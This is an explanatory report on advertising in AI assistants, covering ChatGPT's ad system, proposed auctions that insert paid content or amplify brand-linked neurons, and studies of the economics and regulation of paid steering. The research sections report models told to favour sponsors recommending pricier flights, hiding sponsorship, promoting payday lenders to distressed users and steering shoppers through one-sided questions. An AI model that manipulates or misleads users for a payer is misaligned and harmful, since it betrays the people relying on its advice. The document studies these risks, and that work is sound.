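# Market Discipline and Government Regulation of AI Assistants That Carry Advertising

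## How advertising works in AI assistants, and the choices for governing it

An AI assistant is a consumer product in which a trained system called a large language model, or model for short, answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and, in the cases covered here, also sells the advertising. Until recently, people either paid for the best-known assistants by subscription or used them free at the provider's expense. In February 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, started showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

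Advertising gives a provider two sets of customers who want different things. Someone who asks which mattress to buy wants a good mattress at a fair price, while each mattress company wants to sell its own. An advertisement kept separate from the answer is like one in a newspaper. But the provider also controls the answer, and most users would struggle to tell an honest recommendation from a paid one. Economists call such a service a credence good because buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether the old part was broken. The question for governance is what will keep the provider honest when users can't check its recommendations.

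### ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The test was limited to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The more expensive Plus and Pro plans had no ads, and neither did the plans for businesses and schools. Free users could turn off the ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

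The ads appear below ChatGPT's response. Each has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text, an image and a link, and OpenAI labels it as sponsored. OpenAI says it sells only separate ads, which are labelled ads placed next to or below an answer without changing it. The company also promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, a promise it calls answer independence.

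Choosing an ad involves matching and bidding. In the February test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, so a person looking up recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers may also submit "context hints" that describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product would be relevant, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*. A hint does not guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation. How much the matching relies on a user's chat history varies. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), from the end of August, says the use of wider chat context depends on the country and the user's settings. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that uses the current chat, rough location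 and device, but not earlier chats.

Bidding settles which of the matching ads wins. Advertisers name the most they will pay, either per thousand views or per click, and OpenAI advises newcomers who buy clicks to start at $3 to $5. In late October the company still described the mechanism to advertisers as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a plain second-price auction, as MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* explains, the highest bidder wins but pays only slightly more than the runner-up's bid. Weighting by relevance changes who wins. OpenAI has not given its formula on that page, but in the usual design the auctioneer multiplies each bid by a relevance score and charges the winner just enough to stay ahead:

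score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose one company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5. The scores are 1.0 and 1.5, so the lower bidder wins, and it pays 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = $2 for the click. This gives the provider a reason to show ads that users find useful, but a limited one, because an advertiser with a poor match can still win if it pays a lot more.

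By mid-November OpenAI had removed the sentence about the auction from *Ads in ChatGPT* but kept the instructions on maximum bids. Advertisers evidently still compete by bidding, but the page no longer gives the rule that sets the price. Little else can be inferred from the change.

The product has also changed in other ways since February. In May OpenAI was promoting payment per click alongside payment per view, and it opened a self-service tool to smaller businesses. That month, Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that advertisers in the United States could also reach people who were not logged in, whom the original test had left out. Advertisers can now bid for sales as well. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* explains that the advertiser places a tracking pixel, a small piece of code, on its product and checkout pages. The pixel sends purchase data to OpenAI,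 whose system learns which users and placements tend to produce a sale. Brands can also upload lists of customers' email addresses and aim ads at those people. OpenAI maintains that advertisers never see a user's chats and receive only aggregate results. That may well be true, but OpenAI itself receives purchase data through the pixel and also holds users' conversations.

The ads are likely to keep changing. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers still described them as a beta in late October and warned that formats and delivery would change. MarTech reported a small test of several advertisers sharing one ad unit. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. In advertising, a native ad takes the form of the material around it, but OpenAI did not say what these "more native ways" would be.

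### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The other large providers built on advertising businesses they already had. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' official documentation as of May 2026. Google places ads above and below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. It takes these ads from existing search, shopping and app campaigns, ranks them with its existing auction system, and does not sell the placements separately.

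Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, shows ads below its responses. Microsoft triggers them using the whole conversation in a session, whereas search engines have traditionally used a single query. It also adds an "ad voice", a line of text that explains how the ad relates to what the user was discussing. This line helps label the ad, but it might also make the product more persuasive by linking it to the user's own words.

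Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disclosed no paid placement inside its assistant, Meta AI, in its documentation, though the assistant has a shopping mode that helps people discover products. Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and advertising they see across its platforms. A person could therefore see no ads while talking to Meta AI, but later see ads based on that conversation in another Meta app.

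Not every AI company sells ads in its assistant. Perplexity, an AI search company, shows product cards but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among them, and Anthropic has said that its assistant Claude will stay free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid advertising in Google's separate Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek.

### How much money is at stake

OpenAI's advertising has grown fast from nothing. In August, the company announced ads in 31 European markets. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. Adding the 26 new countries to the 63 in September makes 89, but the briefing gives a total of 83.

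Revenue figures are annualised run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. OpenAI reported a run rate of $1 billion at the end of August. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* had already cautioned that the measure is of little help when revenue is seasonal. Cyber Monday is among the most seasonal days of the year for online shopping, so the $2 billion figure is probably the better guide to the underlying business. That is about 4% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put at $50 billion in October.

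OpenAI says only that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the number is 1.2 billion, ad revenue of $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 per user, and the pre-holiday figure of $2 billion comes to about $1.70. Both estimates are rough. The holiday peak inflates the revenue, but the user count includes subscribers on ad-free plans, under-18s, people who have turned ads off and people in countries where OpenAI sells no ads, so the yearly revenue from each person who does see ads must be higher than the average.

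Even so, $2.50 is less than OpenAI's suggested opening bid for a single click. The company presumably earns nothing from most conversations and makes most of its advertising money from a few, such as those in which someone is about to choose business software or plan a renovation. Slanted answers would also be most profitable in those conversations, so the low average is little reassurance that answers there won't be slanted.

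### Five ways payment can reach a user

Payment can affect a user through an assistant in at least five ways:

1. Separate ads. The provider shows a labelled advertisement beside or below the answer and leaves the answer alone.
2. Paid ranking of options. The user asks for hotels or laptops, and a seller's payment moves its product up the list or onto it.
3. Paid wording or omission. The assistant describes the payer's product more warmly than it otherwise would, or leaves out a drawback or a cheaper rival.
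4. Influence through training or product design. The provider trains the model, or builds the menus, defaults and checkout buttons around it, so that users drift towards whoever pays, without any payment attached to a particular answer.
5. Use of conversations to target ads elsewhere. The provider learns from a chat what the user wants and sells that knowledge, in the form of better-aimed ads, on its other services.

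Paid steering is a change in what the assistant says, ranks or omits that favours someone who pays the provider. Its forms include paid ranking, paid wording and omission, and training can also produce it. It is hidden steering if the provider does not tell the user. The definition excludes a provider that favours its own products and a seller that rewrites its website so that models will pick it up, because neither involves a payment to the provider. Qiu and Mei keep these cases apart because paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preference for competition law, and manipulation by outsiders for better security.

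Qiu and Mei also offer a way to state how much steering there is. Let *x* be a product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the conversation. The influence of a commercial intervention π is the difference it makes to the chance that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user selects it:

influence = P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

The first term is the probability with the intervention, and the second is the probability without it. If an assistant names a hotel in 20 of 100 similar conversations without payment, and in 35 once the hotel pays, the influence is 15 percentage points. A user sees only one of these conversations, and only the paid version. Someone with access to the system could run both versions and compare them, if an unpaid version still exists. If the commercial preference was trained into the model, there may be no unpaid version, and even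 the provider might have trouble determining what the neutral answer would have been.

Advertisers may pay for more than the mention of a product. Qiu and Mei arrange commercial influence in four tiers: which product appears, how the assistant frames a subject, what the user does next, and what the user comes to prefer over the long run. Influence becomes harder to detect and contest with each tier. For example, users can easily spot a sponsored running shoe, but not a gradual effort, over a hundred conversations, to persuade them that running requires expensive shoes.

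Qiu and Mei found no provider that has publicly documented an open auction for placing sponsored content in the text of answers. Researchers have proposed such auctions, however. In some, advertisers bid over a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Others sell a place in one segment of an answer or a position in a generated summary. Official documents are good evidence about separate ads, which providers want advertisers to know about, but much weaker evidence about hidden steering, which a provider would be unlikely to document. Nothing in Qiu and Mei's survey suggests that a major provider practises hidden steering.

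### The range of governance

The lightest option is to have no special rules and rely on market discipline, the pressure on a provider that comes from users and advertisers being able to leave for a rival. A provider that let advertisers pay to influence its answers would lose users to one that did not, if users found out. Disclosure is meant to help them find out. The provider, by law or by choice, labels its ads and tells users when payment has affected an answer. A provider can go further and make public promises, such as answer independence, which are more credible if an outside auditor can test them.

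Deception law, the general consumer law against misleading statements, omissions and practices, serves as a backstop to these. Authorities mostly enforce it after the conduct. It covers new products without a new statute for each, but somebody has to discover the deception and prove it. A rule set in advance forbids or requires a specific practice whether or not that practice has misled anyone yet. For instance, a legislature could prohibit ads in conversations about mental health. OpenAI already kept ads away from that subject in its February test, so the rule might have little immediate effect on ChatGPT, but it would prevent the company from allowing those ads later.

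The most far-reaching options address the provider's incentives. A duty of loyalty would legally require the provider to act in the user's interest when it conflicts with its own, as a lawyer must for a client. A ban on payment would stop a provider from taking commission on what it recommends or, in a stricter form, from carrying advertising at all. Some proposals would also place assistants under collective control, so that the people who depend on an assistant have a say in how it earns money.

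These options can be sorted by whether they reinforce the market or replace it. Market-reinforcing rules help buyers choose well, for example by punishing lies or making sellers reveal a fee, while market-replacing rules make the choice for them by fixing a price or banning a product. This distinction has an influential supporter in Christopher Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition law and the federal law against deceptive business practices. Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, argued that the agency's enforcement "reinforces—rather than supplants—our market economy" and cited law professor Todd Zywicki's 2016 paper on consumer finance, whose title contrasts the two kinds of regulation.

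Mufarrige prefers the reinforcing kind out of a belief that individuals and families know better than government which products suit them, and that markets are too complex to respond well to top-down solutions. Mufarrige was speaking in a personal capacity, about privacy and AI in general, five months before the first ad appeared in ChatGPT. Still, these views suggest which remedies the agency would try first.

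Some rules for assistants are easy to classify. A duty to label ads is market-reinforcing, and a ban on all advertising is market-replacing because it stops users from accepting ads in return for free service. A ban on hidden steering is harder to classify. It looks market-replacing because it would take a practice off the market, but it can also be seen as protecting choice, since no user chose the practice and users who don't know that an answer is paid for cannot weigh that against the price. A duty of loyalty divides people in a similar way. It lets users rely on advice they cannot check, but it also rules out a cheaper, less loyal assistant that some of them might knowingly accept.

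The choice of rules therefore depends largely on what users can notice and act on. If a label or a rival's warning is enough to make people discount paid advice or leave, market-reinforcing rules can provide most of the protection they need, and the free service survives. If people still trust the answers, better information will not protect them, and the case for limiting what providers may sell becomes much stronger.

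## How payment can change an answer, and how far models go along

The simplest way for a provider to sell influence over answers is to write it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Providers already use the system prompt to set the model's tone and tell it today's date, and users normally don't see it. A line asking the model to favour certain sponsors would take minutes to add and could change every day. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, attribute the power of such a line to the system prompt's privileged position over the user's messages. No major provider is known to sell recommendations this way.

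### Auctions for the text of an answer

Researchers have designed more elaborate methods, which *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts by what advertisers bid on. In token-level designs, advertisers bid repeatedly while the model is writing to get their own content in next. A hotel chain might pay to make the model more likely to complete "A good place to stay is" with its name. The repeated bidding slows the answer down, and because the model composes the advertising itself, it may also invent facts about the product. In query-level designs, advertisers bid once on the whole question and the provider inserts an ad written in advance. This is faster but less precise, since a single travel plan may cover flights in one paragraph and hotels in the next.

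Xu and colleagues propose a compromise. The model first writes an answer without any ads, and the provider then places marked, pre-written ads in the gaps between its passages. Advertisers bid on broad genres such as hotels or airlines, and the provider estimates how well each gap fits each genre:

value of a gap to an advertiser = sum over genres of (bid on the genre × probability that the gap fits it)

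A travel company might bid $2 on hotels and $0.50 on airlines. If the gap after a paragraph on accommodation is 80% hotels and 10% airlines, that gap is worth $1.60 + $0.05 = $1.65 to the company. Each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. In a synthetic test with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, a laptop settled the auction in about 1.25 seconds. Unlike token-level bidding, which changes the answer itself, this design would place ads inside the answer but leave the model's own sentences unchanged, so it is much closer to a separate ad than to paid steering.

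### Auctions inside the model

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling changes to the model's internal workings. A model computes each token by passing numbers, called activations, through layers of units called neurons. To find the neurons most closely linked to a particular brand, Yun and colleagues give the model fill-in-the-blank sentences that call for the brand's name, score how much each neuron contributes to that name, and subtract the neuron's average score for rival brands. While the model writes a real answer, they multiply the activations of the *k* highest-scoring neurons by a factor above one. They also rescale the layer so that its overall size stays the same, because the text can otherwise break down into repetition.

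The provider sells *k*, the number of amplified neurons. It offers each advertiser a menu of levels and prices, and the advertiser picks the level with the largest surplus:

surplus = *v* × *C*(*k*) − *p*

Here *v* is what a click is worth to the advertiser, *C*(*k*) is the expected click rate at that level, and *p* is the price. Suppose a click is worth $10. If boosting 50 neurons costs $0.10 and gives a click rate of 2%, the surplus is $0.10. If boosting 200 neurons costs $0.25 and gives a click rate of 3%, the surplus is $0.05, so the advertiser buys the weaker boost.

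The provider sets its prices to raise revenue while maintaining a quality score, which is another model's estimate of how helpful, coherent and responsive the answer is. An answer could score well and still name a worse hotel than the model would otherwise have chosen. The method also leaves the prompt unchanged and the prose natural, so neither a user nor an inspector with a copy of the system prompt would find any trace of the payment. The provider could easily detect the payment's effect by switching the amplification off and comparing the answers.

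The auctions in this literature are proposals. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot. It confirmed OpenAI's account of where ChatGPT's ads appear.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

The system prompt is the route that researchers have tested most thoroughly, because anyone with access to a model can try it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, began with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. Grice held that speakers should say only what they have grounds to believe, give as much information as the listener needs, be relevant and be clear. Wu and colleagues compared these maxims with US advertising law, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission Act, and drew up seven situations in which an assistant can put a sponsor ahead of the user:

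1. It recommends an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one.
2. The user asks to buy from one seller, and it brings up a sponsored rival.
3. It tilts a comparison with lies or flowery language.
4. It does not say that a recommended product is sponsored.
5. It leaves out a sponsored product's flaw.
6. It points the user to a sponsored service for a task it could do itself.
7. It recommends a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user.

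The main experiment tested the first situation. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, and a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random in every trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results. They tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and the customer's social position.

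The instruction was mild in all three versions: "please prioritize displaying flights" from the sponsoring airlines, "try to guide customers" towards them, and a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them. No version required the model to hide the cheaper flight or prohibited recommending it. The choice of wording made no statistically significant difference.

Even so, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives averages for four models that were recent at the time, on this test and two of the others.

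| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose sponsorship when offering a sponsored alternative | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

In the disclosure test, the customer asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. If the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway, Wu and colleagues checked whether it mentioned the sponsorship. On average across the models, 65% of these replies did not mention the sponsorship, while only 21% left out the price. They found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Any harm to the customer came from omission and emphasis, which are harder to catch than a lie.

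The models also rank quite differently from column to column. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four to recommend the expensive flight but almost never disclosed a sponsorship, while Grok 4.1 Fast showed the opposite pattern. A provider that checked only one of these behaviours could easily pick the wrong model.

The loan test is the most troubling. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt named several payday lenders, companies that make short-term, high-cost loans to people who are often desperate. The prompt told the model to promote them when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have followed the instruction without ever mentioning them. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in most trials. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time, although it never promoted a harmless sponsored study service when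 a student asked for help with a maths problem.

### Richer and poorer customers

On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 74% and 0%. Reasoning before answering widened the difference, mainly by making models more likely to recommend the flight to richer customers.

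These figures don't isolate the effect of wealth, however. The richer customers were surgeons and lawyers travelling to retreats, concerts and holidays, while the poorer ones faced a family or housing emergency, so the models may have been reacting partly to the purpose of the trip.

A follow-up experiment stated the customer's wealth and the website's commission outright. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

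log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (cheap fare − expensive fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences be added. The model's basic leaning is α, its sensitivity to the customer's costs is β, and its sensitivity to the company's earnings is γ. An extra cost of $700 is 70% of the wealth of a customer with $1,000 but 0.35% of the wealth of one with $200,000. Most models responded to the cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and less consistently to the commission.

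Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. The request to favour a sponsor evidently mattered far more than the size of the fee. Their α of 0.81 may not be on the same scale as the original 0.86, although they present the two as a close match. Their value is in log-odds, while the values Wu and colleagues report all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

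The models recommended the expensive ticket less often to the people whom the higher fare would hurt most, and one could defend the gap on those grounds. But it didn't protect those customers reliably. When they could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one about 21% of the time.

### Do the results apply to real assistants?

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, on the travel site View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, which is usually desirable. It adds that the lowest fare isn't always the best choice, and that a wealthy traveller might sensibly pay more for a better airline.

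The objection is right about providers. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so their results are no evidence that OpenAI, Google or anyone else gives such instructions to an assistant. The point about airlines is weaker, because random sponsorship should cancel out differences in quality. Obedience doesn't fully explain the results either, because the same mild request produced rates from 28% to 83% in the four models above, and the loan instruction didn't require a recommendation. I think the study shows how little a provider would have to do to change an assistant's answers.

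Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. A provider would have to test such instructions, because they can backfire.

All 23 models are now out of date, and newer evidence is mixed. Maier and colleagues ran the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, as well as on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with a range from 17% to 81%, and all ten did so more often for richer customers. They promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. (A short request from the user for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated the bias towards the sponsored flight.)

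The exact percentages are uncertain. Maier and colleagues used another model to classify the replies, and their sponsored-flight rate for the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which model they used. The share of all replies that concealed a sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. For the loans, they searched for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count warnings against such loans. They checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies is compatible with an error rate of about 10%. The loan result would still hold with an error of that size, but the disclosure figures are much less reliable.

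Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The model asked a simulated shopper one question, and a separate recommender, which did not know who the sponsor was, chose between two products. With a neutral question, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. Telling GPT-6 Sol to remain helpful, but that the platform would profit from the sponsored product, did not change this rate. Explicitly ordering it to ask a one-sided question raised the rate to 70%.

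When an assistant steers a shopper through its choice of question, the steering is easy to miss. Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, the rival's have a longer battery life, and the two sound equally good. The assistant asks only whether comfort or sound matters more. A shopper who cares most about battery life, but prefers comfort to sound, truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the sponsor's pair. Li had a model judge 20 of these recommendations, and it found every one consistent with the visible evidence. An auditor would therefore have to examine the questions as well as the answers.

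The null result for the mild instruction is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Li gave the instruction to the model that asked the question, not to the one that made the choice, and the products and shoppers were artificial. Whether real people follow slanted advice is a separate question, which *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examined by having people choose books.

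A provider may be able to make an agent treat sponsored products more favourably without asking it to. By default, AI shopping agents tend to avoid products labelled as sponsored. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* that this aversion weakens when the system prompt says the agent works for a booking platform. This effect is smaller than a preference for sponsors, but it comes from a job description that looks innocent.

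### Ads that arrive through tools

Paid content can also come from outside the provider's company. Assistants increasingly use other companies' programs, known as tools, to search shops or compare prices, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. When a user asks for a tent, the model may send a request to a shopping tool, which returns a list of products. Any paid items in the list, and any "sponsored" labels on them, become part of the text the model uses to write its answer. The model may repeat those labels or leave them out.

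The advertiser in this case pays the tool's operator rather than the provider, so this is not paid steering in the sense used here, even though the user still gets the recommendation from the assistant.

Such ads already exist, though they are rare. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers and found signs of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. When they sent test queries, 226 servers returned ads. Of the 6,499 ads they checked for disclosure, only 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 65% of the links hid their destination. The count excludes servers that require a login and does not measure how heavily people use each server, so it is a poor guide to how many ads users see.

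Most of the ads with an identifiable source were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys. The operator may have added such a link to a result that would have appeared anyway. Only nine servers carried sponsored items that the operator had inserted. Inserting items can change what the model receives and in what order.

Order and wording both affect a model's choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page still influenced shopping agents that were told to ignore it. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), adding heavy praise to a tool's description made two small models choose it 43 and 44 percentage points more often. An operator can therefore influence an assistant without the provider's help.

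This makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible. On the web, an advertising network or search engine often places and labels ads for many sites, so a regulator can reach those sites through a few companies. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks for AI agents, but only ten servers named a network in their public descriptions. Operators inserted at least 54% of the ads themselves, and the source of another 42% was unclear. Rules aimed at the networks would probably miss most of this advertising.

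If only the provider is responsible, it may have no way of knowing that an unlabelled link earns someone a commission. Making only the operator responsible doesn't stop the model from leaving out the label on an ad that the operator labelled properly. It seems fairer to divide the duty by what each company controls, so that the operator declares the payment and the provider makes sure that the user sees the declaration.

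Pouryousef and colleagues suggest a technical standard that would allow this. Each paid item would carry its label, advertiser, reason for selection and link destination as separate data, so the assistant's interface could display them regardless of what the model wrote. Operators who profit from undisclosed links would have a reason to leave the fields blank. Providers could catch some of these operators by checking links for affiliate codes, but only about 42% of the ad links in the study had one.

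## When competition and reputation punish a biased assistant

A user who stops trusting ChatGPT can ask Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude the same question, usually for free, so the market might keep assistants honest without much help from the law. A provider that expects to serve someone for years has little reason to risk losing them for the few cents a hotel chain might pay for a recommendation, and its rivals have good reason to advertise that companies can't pay to influence their answers.

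### The case for relying on the market

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) makes the fullest legal argument for this view. Chatbots compete with one another and with search engines, newspapers, websites and every other source people consult. Users can easily switch chatbots because a chatbot, unlike a social network, is just as useful if none of their friends use it. They can also check a chatbot's answers against other sources, and Zhang argues that a critical minority doing so is enough to discipline providers. The market doesn't need many firms either. The US telecoms regulator concluded in 2018 that two competing wireline companies were enough to put pressure on internet providers.

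Zhang thinks regulators tend to do worse than markets. They have often overestimated the danger of a new medium, as with early radio, and they know less about the technology than the companies do. Their rules can also keep small firms out and leave the incumbents stronger, which then seems to justify more rules. Zhang cites research finding that digital markets became more concentrated after the European Union's data protection law took effect. Zhang would support rules that help people compare sources, such as transparency and audits, and drop those that dictate what a chatbot may say.

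There is decent evidence that users switch between AI assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants and found that they used an average of 2.83 platforms, though the sample skewed towards tech-savvy users. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. This shift came before ChatGPT carried ads, so it can't have been a reaction to advertising, but it shows that a leading provider can lose market share quickly.

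Competition may also affect how many ads a provider chooses to show. In the model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), a provider decides for each query whether to include ads, knowing that an annoyed user may go elsewhere. As the alternatives improve, including ads is the more profitable choice in fewer cases, or in the same number. This result depends on an assumption about how much long-term value the provider gains from ad-free answers as competition grows, and on users noticing the ads.

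Zhang's argument also holds only as long as critical users "can recognize the output degradation". Zhang concedes that even careful people may miss a decline in search rankings, but expects them to tell a good chatbot from a bad one easily. That seems right if the chatbot writes broken code or invents court cases, but it is much less obvious if a well-written answer recommends the second-best hotel. Zhang was writing in early 2024 about hateful, biased and false output. At that time there was no evidence that providers had any incentive to make their answers worse, but selling recommendations would give them one.

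### When hidden steering pays

Whether users' reactions are enough to deter hidden steering depends on how its profit compares with the business it puts at risk. Let *b* be the provider's gain from steering one conversation. Afterwards a share of users, *d*₁, suspect that the answer was biased. Some would have suspected it anyway, because they distrust advertising or AI companies in general, and *d*₀ is the share who suspect bias when there is none. Only the difference counts as a cost of steering. Of the users it makes suspicious, a share *e* leave, and each takes away *V*, the profit the provider expected to make from that user in future. Hidden steering therefore pays if

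*b* > (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *e* × *V*

Suppose, for illustration, that a steered conversation brings in 5 cents, steering raises the share of suspicious users by 3 percentage points, and a user is worth $10. If 10% of the suspicious users leave, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.10 × $10, or 3 cents, so steering is profitable. If 30% leave, the loss is 9 cents and steering is unprofitable. Steering breaks even when just under 17% leave.

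The 5 cents is at least a realistic order of magnitude. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that one advertiser paid $1.72 per click in ChatGPT. If a slanted answer made a click at that price 3 percentage points more likely, the provider would gain about 5 cents. But Rijo calculates that a ChatGPT click is worth only about $0.26 to advertisers at the rate of return they get from Google. At that price, the provider would gain less than a cent from the same slant, and steering would lose money even if only 10% of suspicious users left.

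The provider could also steer only the conversations that are worth the most to advertisers. If 30% of suspicious users leave, steering is still profitable in any conversation where it brings in more than 9 cents. People probably check big purchases more carefully, which would raise the cost of steering them, but the gain from a single sale can be hundreds of times larger. Reputation could therefore protect users on everyday questions but not on expensive purchases.

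The value of a user is just as uncertain. At the earlier estimate of roughly $2.50 per user a year, ad revenue would take four years to reach $10, and the provider also has to pay for the computing that each free user consumes. A free user may later subscribe, however. A 5% chance that someone takes out a $20-a-month subscription for a year adds $12 in expected revenue, which is more than the $10. This gives the provider a reason to be careful with free users, but it also creates an odd incentive, because the provider gains subscription revenue if a suspicious user upgrades to an ad-free plan instead of leaving.

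Private suspicion is only one of the risks. A journalist, a researcher or an employee could expose the practice, and millions of users who never suspected anything would hear about it on the same day. If the provider steers *N* conversations, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* the resulting loss, steering pays only if

*N* × *b* > *N* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *e* × *V* + *q* × *L*

In the earlier case where 10% of suspicious users leave, each steered conversation makes a net 2 cents, so a billion of them would bring in $20 million. If exposure would drive away 5% of a billion users worth $10 each, the provider would lose $500 million, so steering would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 4%. But 30 billion steered conversations would bring in $600 million, and with these numbers even certain exposure wouldn't deter the provider. A scheme that large would be harder to conceal,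 though, and the reaction to it would presumably be worse.

The likelihood of exposure depends on how the provider steers users. Selling recommendations takes salespeople, engineers and paying advertisers, any of whom could reveal the practice. A commercial preference that enters through training may involve far fewer people. Outsiders are already watching the visible ads, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees them. Simon, in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, thinks the backlash against hidden commercial influence could be severe and lead to lawsuits and regulatory crackdowns. Part of the provider's loss from exposure would then come from legal action, so market discipline is stronger where the law supports it.

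### Why users may not notice

The weakest part of the case for market discipline is the assumption that users will notice bias. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that people can judge before they buy, such as clothes, from goods they judge by using them, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers often can't judge even after using them. A hotel recommendation combines the last two categories. The guest finds out whether the room is clean but not whether the assistant passed over a better hotel at a lower price, so a customer can be satisfied with a steered recommendation.

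Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested what keeps sellers of credence goods honest, using 936 participants who traded as buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment but didn't know which. The seller learned which one the buyer needed, then chose what to provide and what to charge. A dishonest seller could provide too little, provide too much, or charge for the expensive treatment while delivering the cheap one. The experiment varied four conditions in all 16 combinations: whether sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), whether buyers could verify which treatment they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether buyers could choose among several sellers (competition).

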